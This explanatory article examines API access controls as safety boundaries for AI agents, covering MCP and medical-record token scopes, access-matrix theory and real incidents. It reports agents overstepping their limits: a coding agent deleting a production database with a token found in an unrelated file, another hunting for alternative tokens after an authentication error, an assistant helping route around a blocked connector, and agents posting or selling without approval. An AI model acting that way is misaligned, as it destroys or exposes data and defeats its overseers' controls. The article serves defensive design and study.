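# API access controls as a safety boundary for AI systems

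## How an API decides what an AI system may read

An application programming interface (API) lets one program ask another for data or for an action. API access controls are the rules a server uses to decide which of these requests to grant. They matter for AI because many AI systems now work as agents. An agent is an AI model connected to software that carries out the actions the model requests. For example, an agent that trades for an investment firm might be authorized to move funds between the firm's accounts but not to read anyone's medical records. Whether it is actually unable to reach those records depends on the servers, the software and everyone else who handles the data.

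### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks the trading agent to move 5,000 dollars from a cash account to a settlement account. The surrounding software gives the model this request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description in plain words and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. The model responds with a short piece of structured text that names the transfer tool and fills in the two accounts and the amount. No money has moved yet, because "the model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the Claude models.

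The software now parses the text, pulls out the arguments and builds an ordinary request to the bank's server. It attaches a token, a string the server uses to determine what the sender may do. The server first authenticates the sender, establishing who it is, and then authorises the request, deciding whether that sender may have what it asks for. If both steps succeed, the server makes the transfer and returns a confirmation. Otherwise it returns an error. The software copies the answer into the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next words. The model may then call another tool or reply to the user. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for that company's models, where the code also runs on the application's side.

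So the software holds the permission, and the model only supplies text, which would achieve nothing in an application that had no token to send with it. Developers can limit the model's part further. OpenAI advises them not to ask the model for arguments that the program already knows. For example, if a customer has already picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should have no field for an order number, and the code should supply it. OpenAI presents this as a way to make tool calls work better, but it also protects data, since the model cannot name another customer's order if the tool has no field for one.

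Some set-ups blur this division. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the result has usually reached the model before the developer's application sees anything, so the developer can't inspect the request first. A shell tool, which lets the model run commands on a computer, blurs the division further. If those commands can open the file that holds the token, the model can print the token into its own context and then has the permission too.

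### An instruction in a prompt and a refusal by a server

Someone who wants to keep an agent out of patient files can write "do not open patient files" in the prompt or configure the records server to refuse the agent's token. The two methods may produce the same results for months, but only the server's refusal is independent of what the model writes. The instruction is one piece of text among others in the model's context, and the request goes out whenever the model fails to follow it. This may happen because the model misjudges the task or because it treats text in a document it is reading as an instruction (prompt injection).

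Even if failures are rare, at least one becomes likely over many tasks. For illustration, if a model obeys the instruction in 99.9% of tasks and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Independence is a generous assumption because an attacker will look for the inputs on which the model fails.

Microsoft's security guidance on AI agents lists relying on prompts "instead of hard authorization boundaries" as a common pitfall. The guidance gives no measured failure rates, so this is an argument about design. It holds for any failure rate above zero, because a prompt is a bad place for a rule that must never fail. Prompts are still useful for guiding when a model uses its tools. OpenAI tells developers to describe in the system prompt when to use each function and when not to, and a prompt can express distinctions that few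 permission systems can, such as opening a file only if the patient has asked about it today.

A developer can also leave the tool for patient files out of the application. This does enforce the restriction, because the application then has no code to fetch them. But if the token behind the remaining tools also grants access to patient files, the protection depends on the application having no flaws. Microsoft therefore recommends that every downstream service check roles and scope again on each call rather than rely on the calling software's checks.

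### Tokens, scopes and MCP

Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, like a cinema ticket. Its scope is the list of operations and data it is valid for. Tokens and scopes are easiest to see in practice in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard from late 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data sources. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) likens an MCP server to an ordinary web API.

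Under the access rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the software around the model first sends a request without a token. The server answers with error 401 ("unauthorized") and can name the scope (permission) required, such as `files:read`. The software then sends the user to an authorisation server, which issues a token once the user approves. The software must attach this token to every later request. The server receiving the request must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server, so that a token for a calendar does not open a file store. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should answer with error 403 ("forbidden") and name what is missing.

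This procedure is sound but has several weaknesses. MCP makes authorisation optional, and servers that talk to the agent through a local process are supposed to take their credentials from the machine's environment instead. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes in its security guidance that tying a token to one server works only where the authorisation server supports it, and warns that tokens can be stolen from a client's storage or a server's logs. The people who build the server also decide what each scope covers, so `files:read` could allow access to one folder or to every file the user owns.

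Software that receives a 403 error may still gain access. Model Context Protocol recommends that software acting for a user respond to the error by requesting a new token that combines the scopes it requested earlier with the missing ones. If the user has to approve the request, access then depends on how that person responds to a dialog box. Microsoft describes how permissions widen in the same way inside organisations. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. Later the agent's job grows to include fixing the problems it finds, which requires write access, and the team grants more than it intended and moves on.

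### Least privilege and complete mediation

The principles behind these controls date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave eight rules for designing protection mechanisms. One is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. The paper uses an airline to illustrate the need for different permissions. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger lists for his own flights. The airline may want to withhold such lists from the reservation agent, so that a police request for one goes to the right level of management. The main benefit the paper claims for least privilege is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, though it does not prevent one.

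Another of the rules is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Each request must pass through an enforcement point, the part of the software that allows or refuses it. The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as much as in normal running. It also makes stored decisions suspect, because if the owner withdraws a permission after the system has stored a "yes", the stored answer is wrong until someone updates it. For example, a token may keep working for an hour after its holder has lost the right to the data.

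Saltzer and Schroeder also hold that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion, which they call fail-safe defaults. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to lock out someone who then complains, while a mistake in one that excludes tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed. If the trading agent's token covers only transfers, the agent cannot read medical records, and nobody has to list them as forbidden. An instruction such as "Do not open patient files" leaves everything open except what somebody remembered to name.

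### Permission and authority

An API that checks every request can still fail to keep data secret, because the data can be passed on after the API releases it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a party may do directly, from authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through others. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from work by Bishop and Snyder in 1979. It is now usually credited to Mark Miller, whose definitions were informal. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) proposed formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited*.

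Without any change to its own permissions, the trading agent might gain access to patient accounts through a billing assistant that can read them and answers questions from other programs. Whether it does depends on the assistant's access rights, the open channel between the two, and how the assistant behaves. An auditor can look up the access rights and the channel in the configuration, but Miller and Shapiro point out that these alone can give only a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If no path of permissions leads from the accounts to the agent, the agent cannot obtain them by any overt route. If there is a path, the answer depends on how the programs along it behave. With conventional software, an engineer can at least study the code. Inspecting a language model reveals much less about how it will behave, so the cautious answer remains "maybe" when a model is on the path.

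Programs also routinely run with more authority than their task needs, and Miller and Shapiro show why with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program must be able to open every file the user can open, because the user could have named any of them. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the command shell opens the two files and passes only those to the copying program, which needs no other access. An agent that receives a user's whole account and the name of a document has more authority than it needs, as `cp` does. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether least privilege in the 1975 sense meant least permission or least authority, but keeping data from an agent requires limiting its authority.

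### Four conditions

The claim that an agent cannot reach certain medical records is a negative one, and Saltzer and Schroeder warn that negative claims are hard to prove because the proof has to anticipate every threat. The task is more manageable if we list the ways a record's content could enter the agent's context. The agent's token may cover the record, a server may return the record even though the token doesn't cover it, someone else may give the agent the record, or the agent may infer the content without the record. Four conditions must hold to rule out all of these.

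1. The grant matches what its owner meant. A householder gives a plumber the key to the cellar and forgets that it also fits the front door. The lock is in perfect order and the plumber can walk into the house. Saltzer and Schroeder expected errors of this kind wherever users have to translate what they want protected into a very different specification language.

2. The server checks every request against the grant. A cinema may sell the right tickets and inspect each one at the main entrance, but if the fire exit stands open, people will get in without one.

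3. Nobody with access passes the data on. A client properly tells a tax adviser what she earns, and the adviser sells the figure to a firm that compiles mailing lists. The example comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who found that computer systems able to restrict data after its release were rare and incomplete. Engineers now call such restrictions information-flow control. Passing data on need not involve bad faith, either: a "confused deputy" is a program that someone leads into using its own permissions for a party who lacks them.

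4. The agent cannot learn the data without reading it. Nine people in an office earn 50,000 dollars on average. A tenth joins, and the average rises to 52,000. Anyone who sees both averages can subtract 450,000 from 520,000 and find that the newcomer earns 70,000, without ever opening a payroll file. Access to data, in the phrase of Miller and Shapiro, is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited".

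By itself, an API server can only check requests against the permissions it has been given. It enforces mistaken permissions the same way as correct ones, and it cannot monitor what an authorised reader does with the data afterwards. If an agent infers a diagnosis from other facts, the agent never requests the record containing that diagnosis, so the server has no such request to check.

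## A trading agent with no route to medical records

The trading agent in the first section has had real counterparts since 27 May 2026, when the American brokerage Robinhood opened its trading platform to customers' AI agents. A brokerage and a hospital are a good test of the access boundary at its strongest, because they are separate organisations with separate servers and neither has any reason to accept the other's access tokens.

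### Robinhood's agentic accounts

A customer connects an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to Robinhood's MCP server. According to FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, the manual for a third-party service that runs such agents, the customer signs in and approves the access at Robinhood, which suggests that Robinhood issues the access token itself. The customer also opens an agentic account, separate from her other holdings, and deposits money into it. Robinhood (2026) promised at launch that the agent "only has access to the funds you deposit into that account."

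That promise is about money, but the agent can read data well beyond the account it trades in. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts and their numbers, every position and balance, the transaction and order history, and the watchlists. So a customer who gives the agent 500 dollars to trade with also lets it read about the 80,000 dollars in her other account. The agent needs some of this access, since it can't check a portfolio for concentration risk without seeing the portfolio. But Robinhood set tighter limits for a credit card product it launched the same day. An agent with that card gets one virtual card with a spending limit, and by default it can't see the customer's main card number or any other account information.

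Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools that date from when agents could trade only shares. `get_accounts` returns all the customer's accounts, `review_equity_order` simulates an order and returns warnings, and `place_equity_order` places one. None of the ten moves money out of Robinhood. However, the list is incomplete, and Robinhood says there that it will add more tools, so the list does not guarantee that agents lack a withdrawal tool now or will lack one later.

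The customer gets a push notification for every trade and can follow the agent's activity in a live feed. She can pause trading by disconnecting the agent with a tap. Robinhood describes no alert for an agent that only reads an order history. The agent can show her a preview before placing an order, but it can trade without her confirmation if she has told it to.

In late September Robinhood added its own agents, which run on OpenAI and Anthropic models inside the app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that roughly 29 million customers had access and that over 150,000 had already opened accounts for outside agents. Users can cap how much the in-app agent trades at a time and require it to get approval for each transaction. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says these approvals are on by default.

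Robinhood's lists of readable data and of tools include no health information, so none of this access extends to medical records. An agent that sees card payments to a clinic might guess at an illness, but it would be inferring this rather than reading a record. Robinhood can't follow its data once the agent has read them. It warns customers that data shared with an AI provider leave its security environment and fall under the provider's terms, and that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents. Of the four conditions, Robinhood's server can meet the two about grants and checks, but it can't control what the agent passes on or infers.

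### A hospital token, part by part

On the medical side, many record servers issue tokens under a standard called SMART on FHIR. FHIR is a common format for health data. It divides a record into "resources" of different types, such as Patient, Observation and AllergyIntolerance. SMART is the set of rules by which an app obtains a token to read or change them. HL7's *SMART App Launch*, from the standards body responsible for both, gives a scope for an app that needs laboratory results and nothing else:

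`patient/Observation.rs?category=…|laboratory`

The dots stand in for the address of the list that defines the category codes. The rest breaks down as follows.

- `patient/` confines the token to one patient's data. The scope does not name her. The authorisation server does that in a separate field, which it sends along with the token.
- `Observation` is the type of resource. It takes in laboratory results, blood pressure readings and other measurements.
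- `.rs` allows the app to read and to search. The full set of letters is `cruds`, for create, read, update, delete and search. An app with only `c` could add new results to a record without being able to read the old ones.
- `?category=…|laboratory` narrows the observations to laboratory results.

The last part restricts access slightly less than it appears to. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts the standard for the United States, notes that such a scope covers every matching resource, even if it also belongs to other categories. The app therefore gets any result that a hospital has filed under both "laboratory" and a more sensitive category.

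A scope also sets only the maximum access an app can have, and the user's own permissions can limit it further. If a doctor approves an app for `user/*.cruds`, which covers everything the user can reach, the app still can't reach anything the doctor can't. The standard leaves users' permissions to each hospital, and they can make the server's answers hard to interpret. HL7 allows a server to answer a search with code 200 ("OK") and leave out results the user may not see, so an agent that receives three laboratory results can't tell whether the patient has more.

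### Two refusals

Suppose the trading agent's software sends its Robinhood token to the hospital server and requests a patient's laboratory results. The server must first verify where the token came from. HL7 does not prescribe a token format, but a server will commonly check a digital signature against the key of the authorisation server it trusts, or query that server to confirm the token is genuine. Robinhood's token fails either check, and the hospital server returns a 401 error. Because it cannot authenticate the request, it never checks the token's scope, so the permissions Robinhood granted make no difference.

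Suppose the hospital has issued the agent its own token, with the scope `patient/Appointment.rs`, so that it can plan around the customer's appointments. The token is valid and identifies the patient, but its scope doesn't include observations, so the server returns a 403 error when the agent requests them.

The laboratory results are not released in either case, but releasing them would take fewer mistakes after the 403 than after the 401. The hospital that returns the 403 already accepts the agent's software as a client, so one wider scope, approved by the patient in a dialog box, would be enough. After the 401, the hospital's own authorisation server would have to issue a token to software it has never dealt with, on the approval of somebody entitled to the record, and no error at the brokerage can cause that. By contrast, in a hospital group whose finance and clinical systems accept tokens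 from the same issuer, only the scope separates a billing token from a clinical one, so a single badly written scope could give a billing token access to clinical records.

The customer, however, can undo the separation in a few minutes, because Claude and ChatGPT both accept connections to many services. If she connects the same assistant to her brokerage and her patient portal, it holds a valid token for each. Both servers then behave correctly, and both sets of data end up in one model's context. Separate issuers ensure that the brokerage token can't open her medical records, but they don't ensure that the agent has no other route to them.

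### The shared inbox

To support the larger claim, an auditor has to look at what everyone may do, usually with an access matrix. The matrix has a row for each active party (a "subject") and a column for each thing that needs protection (an "object"). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

Suppose the billing assistant from the first section belongs to the hospital and emails the customer its answers about invoices. The customer has let the trading agent read their inbox so that it can see upcoming bills and keep enough cash ready.

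| | Brokerage accounts | Hospital records | Shared inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading agent** | read, trade | none | read |
| **Billing assistant** | none | read | write |

The customer asks the hospital why her latest bill is so high. The billing assistant looks at her record and replies that the charge is for a blood test her doctor ordered after diagnosing diabetes. The next morning, the trading agent searches her inbox for bills, and the diagnosis enters its context.

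Every step in this story used a right listed in the table. The hospital server received one request, from a program with permission to make it. The agent's cell under "hospital records" is still empty, and a direct request from the agent to the hospital server would still have returned a 401. The agent has gained authority over the record, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, without gaining any permission. The first two conditions therefore still hold, but the third has failed.

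A matrix can represent this, but only if whoever draws it up thinks of it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described how a matrix changes over time through commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, alters the matrix. One of their examples is an "indirect read", in which one subject reads an object through another subject that has access to it. The inbox needs a command along the same lines:

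```
command RELAY(agent, assistant, inbox, records)
  if   read in (assistant, records)
  and  write in (assistant, inbox)
  and  read in (agent, inbox)
  then enter read into (agent, records)
       delete read from (agent, records)
end
```

The last two operations cancel out, leaving the matrix unchanged. They are included because they briefly place the right to read in the agent's cell, which marks the point at which the data reach the agent. Harrison and colleagues count this brief appearance of the right as a leak, and without the command the same matrix would be judged safe.

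They also advise anyone who runs such a test to remove the "reliable" subjects from the matrix first. Otherwise the test will always find a leak, since the owner of a file can always give others access to it. If the hospital regards its billing assistant as reliable, it deletes that row and the leak disappears from the analysis. The result therefore depends on the hospital's judgement of reliability, which doesn't come from the mathematics. It is safer to keep the row for an assistant built on a language model, because its behaviour is hard to predict by inspection.

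### Whether a right can ever leak

With six cells and one command, anyone can find the leak by looking, but a company has thousands of cells and many commands, and one command may create the conditions for the next. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that whether a given right can ever appear in a cell where it was absent is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every matrix and every set of commands.

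In their deliberately simple model, a command has no loops and does no arithmetic. It can test whether rights are present and carry out a fixed sequence of six kinds of operation: enter or delete a right, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. The proof shows that these commands can still simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table of rules uses the symbol under the head and the machine's current state to determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters, and whether the head moves left or right.

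Harrison and colleagues turn each cell of the tape into a subject. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which only the subject under the head holds. Each rule of the machine becomes one command, or two if the rule moves the head right.

When a machine in state *q* reads the symbol *X* in cell 2, its rule might be to write *Y*, move left and change to state *p*. The matching command checks that subject 1 owns subject 2 and that subject 2 holds the rights *q* and *X* over itself. It then replaces *q* and *X* with *Y*, and gives subject 1 the right *p* over itself. If the head moves past the last cell used so far, another command creates a subject to serve as the next cell.

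The matrix now goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. By a classic result, no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it ever reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always determine whether a right leaks would be able to determine this, so no such algorithm can exist.

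Although no hospital runs its permissions as a Turing machine, the construction relies on ordinary operations: checking for rights, passing them on, and creating new subjects. A platform on which agents can start other agents and give them permissions has all of these. The question may still be decidable for this particular platform, but nobody can count on a general-purpose checker to settle it.

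The 1976 proof concerns whether a right can leak to anyone at all, whereas the hospital wants to know whether this agent can get at these records. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, showed that this narrower question is undecidable too. They also found two errors in the original paper, neither of which affects the main theorem.

Harrison and colleagues note that their result does not rule out proofs of safety for particular systems, and that a particular system in a particular state may well have one. They compare this to programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether some sentence in it has two readings, but designers routinely write grammars they can prove unambiguous by keeping to a restricted kind for which a test exists.

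### Restricted models

The same paper makes a first attempt at such a restriction, showing that safety becomes decidable if every command performs just one operation. Tripunitara and Li found an error in the proof, which ignores deletions even though the paper's own definition counts removing a right and then restoring it as a leak. They supplied a corrected proof, so the result stands. Harrison and colleagues themselves called these systems "not terribly realistic," and the result has little practical use because a single command can't both create a file and make its creator the owner.

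Another option is to forbid the creation of new subjects and objects. The number of possible matrices is then finite, so an algorithm can in principle check them all. The table above has six cells, and each may contain or lack each of three rights (read, write and trade), which makes 2^18 = 262,144 possible tables. With 100 programs and 1,000 stores of data, the number is 2^300,000. There may be cleverer methods than checking every table, but Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem. Real computers are finite, which makes the problem decidable in principle, but this doesn't provide a practical way to solve it for large systems.

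The take-grant model gave a much better answer. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) introduced it in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, where they observed that protection rules can look simple and still interact in extremely complex ways. They therefore fixed the rules once and for all. Snyder (1980) sets them out on a graph in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. The parties are points, and an arrow from one to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Whoever has the "take" right over a party can acquire any right that party holds. Whoever has the "grant" right over a party can give it any right of their own. Only two other operations change the graph. A subject can create a new party, with whatever rights over it the subject likes, and it can remove rights that it holds.

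If every party is active, one of them can obtain a right exactly when somebody already has it and a chain of take and grant arrows links the two. Surprisingly, the direction of the arrows makes no difference. If Anna has only "grant" over Carl, she can give him rights but can't take any from him. But she can create a new object with "take" and "grant" over it, and give Carl the "grant" right over that object. Carl then puts the right she wants into the object, and Anna takes it out. Passive objects make the conditions more complicated, but an algorithm can still check them in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the parties may create as many new objects as they like.

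For the trading agent, this gives a proof. Consider a diagram with the brokerage and the agent on one side and the hospital and its billing assistant on the other, without the inbox or the customer, and with no arrows between the sides. Taking and granting only add an arrow between parties that a third party already connects. Creating adds a new party connected only to its maker, and removing adds nothing. No sequence of these steps can connect the two sides, so the agent can never obtain the right to read the records.

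Both omissions matter. The customer may hand over her own record, so adding her to the graph changes the answer to "yes, if she cooperates". This is correct, and the hospital can treat her as a reliable subject and remove her again. The inbox is a harder case. Reading and writing are ordinary rights in this model, unlike "take" and "grant", so adding the inbox doesn't change the test's correct result that the agent can't get the right to read the records. But the agent still gets the diagnosis through the inbox. Bishop and Snyder extended the model in 1979 to cover information flow in cases like this.

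Sharing assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder also asks when a party can steal a right, that is, obtain it even though nobody who held it at the start grants it. The owner may still help in other ways, and Snyder notes that someone could trick an owner into doing so, which is close to the confused deputy problem. He also gives a method for finding the smallest number of parties that must act before a right can spread. An auditor would want to know this number because a leak that needs one misled assistant is more worrying than one that needs four.

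How far these results apply to working systems depends on how well four rules can describe them. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, applied the model to an existing system and concluded that, with the proper extensions, it can be used to look for weaknesses. Researchers have also looked for richer models that remain decidable. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on these theorems, credits Minsky and Sandhu with further exploring the boundary between decidable and undecidable models.

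### Permissions that keep changing

A take-grant proof covers every change that its rules allow, because the test accounts for all sequences of steps. It doesn't cover changes from outside the graph, which are common on agent platforms. Robinhood's agents could trade only shares at first. The Information reported that the company soon added options and planned to add crypto. The comparison site Finder later listed crypto as well, when trade approvals were still rolling out. None of these additions brings an agent closer to medical records, but each is a new right that earlier analyses didn't include.

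A hospital token can come to cover more data without anyone changing it. HL7 warns that a wildcard scope such as `patient/*.rs` covers every type of resource on the server, "both now and in the future." If a patient approves that scope when the server offers only her name and date of birth, and the hospital later adds genetic data, the scope covers that data too.

The remedy is to repeat the test at every change, which the restricted model makes practical. For a graph with 10,000 parties and 100,000 arrows, the work is proportional to their total, 110,000, which is a trivial amount for a computer. An organisation could run the test before each new permission takes effect and refuse any permission that opens a path to the records. It could also skip the test and remove rights until there is obviously no path. If the trading agent loses its access to the inbox, the path in the table is gone,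 but the customer then has to tell the agent about her bills herself.

But someone has to be able to draw the graph. Robinhood knows what its own token allows, but not what else the customer has connected to her assistant. The hospital can see who reads her medical records and has no view of who reads her email. Because the two systems are separate, the brokerage token doesn't work at the hospital, but each organisation also sees only its own part of the matrix. The company that runs the customer's AI assistant comes closest to seeing the whole matrix, since it may well store the tokens for all her accounts, but even it doesn't know who can write to her inbox.

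## Permissions wider than their owners intended: the PocketOS token

An access matrix helps only if its entries match what each token really allows. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, learned on 24 April 2026 that one of its tokens allowed more than it intended, when an AI agent used the token to delete its production database. No one has reported that the agent disclosed any data. But the token failed the first of the four conditions, that a grant matches what its owner meant, and the same fault can just as easily let an agent read data it was not meant to see.

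### One request to Railway

The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the main account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The sequence of events below comes from him alone, except where Railway, the hosting company, confirmed it.

PocketOS hosted its system on Railway in separate environments, with production for customers and staging for developers to try out changes. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, and was doing a routine task in staging. When some credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that stores a database's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

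The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where its services appear. The agent used it in a single API request, and Railway's server deleted a production volume and its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds. The newest backup he could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

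When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what happened. The reply also quotes one of the agent's standing rules, which forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover cloud storage. Lists of prohibited actions often have gaps like this.

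### Railway's reply

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and that the API had carried out the request as it would one from any script. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whatever its customers configure, and it restored the database in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April saying that Railway had recovered the data. PocketOS and its customers still had days of disruption, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

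The two accounts disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so that every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had one of the broadest kind. Railway's *Public API*, the company's guide for developers, lists four kinds:

- An account token covers everything its owner can do, in every workspace.
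- A workspace token covers one workspace, the area a team shares.
- A project token covers one environment within one project.
- An OAuth token covers what a user has approved for an outside application.

So Crane was wrong about environments, but he seems to have been right about operations. The guide describes no way to make an account, workspace or project token that can change a domain but not delete a volume. Abdelwahab also concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. An outside developer who tried the process for The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* found no warning about the token's powers and no way to limit them.

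Railway's server therefore worked as an API server should. It authenticated the token and confirmed that the token's permissions covered the request. PocketOS believed the token gave access only to its domain settings, but Railway had issued it with access to the whole account.

The token also allowed data to be read. The same API manages environment variables, the settings where applications commonly keep their database passwords. An agent looking for customer records could have requested those passwords instead.

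Railway has since changed the API to keep a deleted volume for 48 hours before erasing it, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). The company's web dashboard already did this. The delay is a good remedy for deletion, but there is no equivalent for reading, because a medical record can't be taken back once an agent's provider has received it.

### Which limits would have refused the request

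The agent searched the files, read the token, and sent the request. A narrower token would have changed only the outcome of the request.

| What the token covers | Change a production domain | Delete the production volume |
|---|---|---|
| The whole account (as at PocketOS) | allowed | allowed |
| The staging environment | refused | refused |
| The production environment | allowed | allowed |
| Domain operations only | allowed | refused |
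| Named domains only | allowed | refused |

Railway offered tokens limited by environment, but such a token might not have prevented the deletion. Custom domains usually lead customers to the live service. If PocketOS's domains did, the company would have needed a production token to manage them, and the agent could still have deleted the production volume with it. Crane doesn't say which environment the domains belonged to.

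A limit by operation blocks the deletion in either environment, but it still lets the agent remove a production domain, which would take the service offline until someone put it back. The effect of a limit by resource depends on how the provider defines resources. If the token covers only the domains, the agent can't reach the volume, but if it covers "the booking service and everything attached to it", the volume may well be included. A tight grant for this job needs all three limits, so that the agent can only add and remove domains, in production, for one service. *Designing Safe Agent Permissions* (Ugochukwu, 2026) recommends defining each permission this way, as a combination of agent, action and resource that a server checks on each call.

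None of these limits keeps the agent from searching for tokens, and a refusal may prompt it to search again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's logs in which its coding agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. A developer's machine that holds both a narrow token and a broad one is therefore about as safe as it would be with only the broad one.

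### Secrets in one file, and a second way in

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two incidents in which people gave agents this kind of access during ordinary work. The security company NordLayer found both with its own product for monitoring AI use, so it has a commercial interest in such stories.

In one case, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to look at proposed changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file that contained the access token it needed. The file also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in each of ten sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to an outside AI provider. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant printed all the computer's environment variables, which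 exposed more passwords.

The engineer meant to grant access to one token, but an operating system normally grants access to a whole file, so the permission also covered every other line. Splitting the file would have taken a few minutes. A server couldn't have detected the exposure, because each password was valid and nobody had yet tried to use it.

In the other incident, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, a system for internal documents, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether creating an API token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it would. The new token presumably carried the employee's own permissions, as the credentials of many workplace assistants do, so Confluence had no basis for rejecting it. The company had restricted the MCP connection but still let employees create tokens.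 To keep agents away from those pages, it would have had to control who could create tokens, or have Confluence distinguish an employee's own requests from those an agent makes on the employee's behalf.

### Advice that an employee carried out

In March 2026, an agent at Meta helped expose data without using any permission over that data. According to Futurism, which relayed reports by The Information and The Verge, an engineer asked the in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could view company and user data that they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

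Meta's spokesperson said that no user data had been mishandled and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question." This is nearly right as a description of permissions. The agent could post on the forum, but only the employee could change who had access to the data. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent lacked permission to open the data but, given a trusting colleague, had enough authority to get it opened. The mistake was most clearly in allowing the agent to post without review. A narrower token for the data would have made no difference, because the employee used their own.

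The spokesperson blamed the employee, who knew the advice came from a bot and could have checked it. That may be fair to the agent, but a company can't treat an employee as a reliable subject in its access matrix if the employee follows an unreliable agent's instructions without checking them.

### "Always"

In September 2026 Meta's consumer agent, Muse, accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Mint reports that Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, thinking it would still consult him about offers. Meta said it would make the prompt clearer, and that Muse had not breached any privacy controls.

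Robb, like Crane, granted a permission for one purpose and discovered how much it allowed when an agent used it. But "Always" also took away a chance for Robb to notice the mistake. If Muse had asked again, Robb would have seen the price and the address in the request. Anyone who grants a standing permission has to guess whether they would approve every future sale, without seeing the details of each one.

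### Keeping tokens away from the agent

The most direct way to prevent incidents like the one at PocketOS is to keep usable tokens where the agent can't read them. The developer puts them in a vault or a separate program, which attaches the token and sends the request when the agent asks for an action. This restores the division of labour described in the first section.

It works only if the agent can't read the program's memory or files, so in practice the agent needs its own user account, container or machine. Anthropic describes such isolation as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Developers also lose the convenience that led someone to keep the token in a file.

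Railway's own MCP server follows part of this plan. A user signs in through a browser and picks which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the server issues short-lived tokens that are never stored on disk. Abdelwahab adds that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue," but that is true at most for requests that go through the server. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to the API, and another agent could do the same with an old token it found.

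### A token for one task

*The Agent Access Model* proposes giving each task its own token, which expires when the task ends. Silverlock wrote it for Cloudflare, which sells network and security services. The proposal is a reference architecture, a plan for how components should fit together, with a worked example but no test results.

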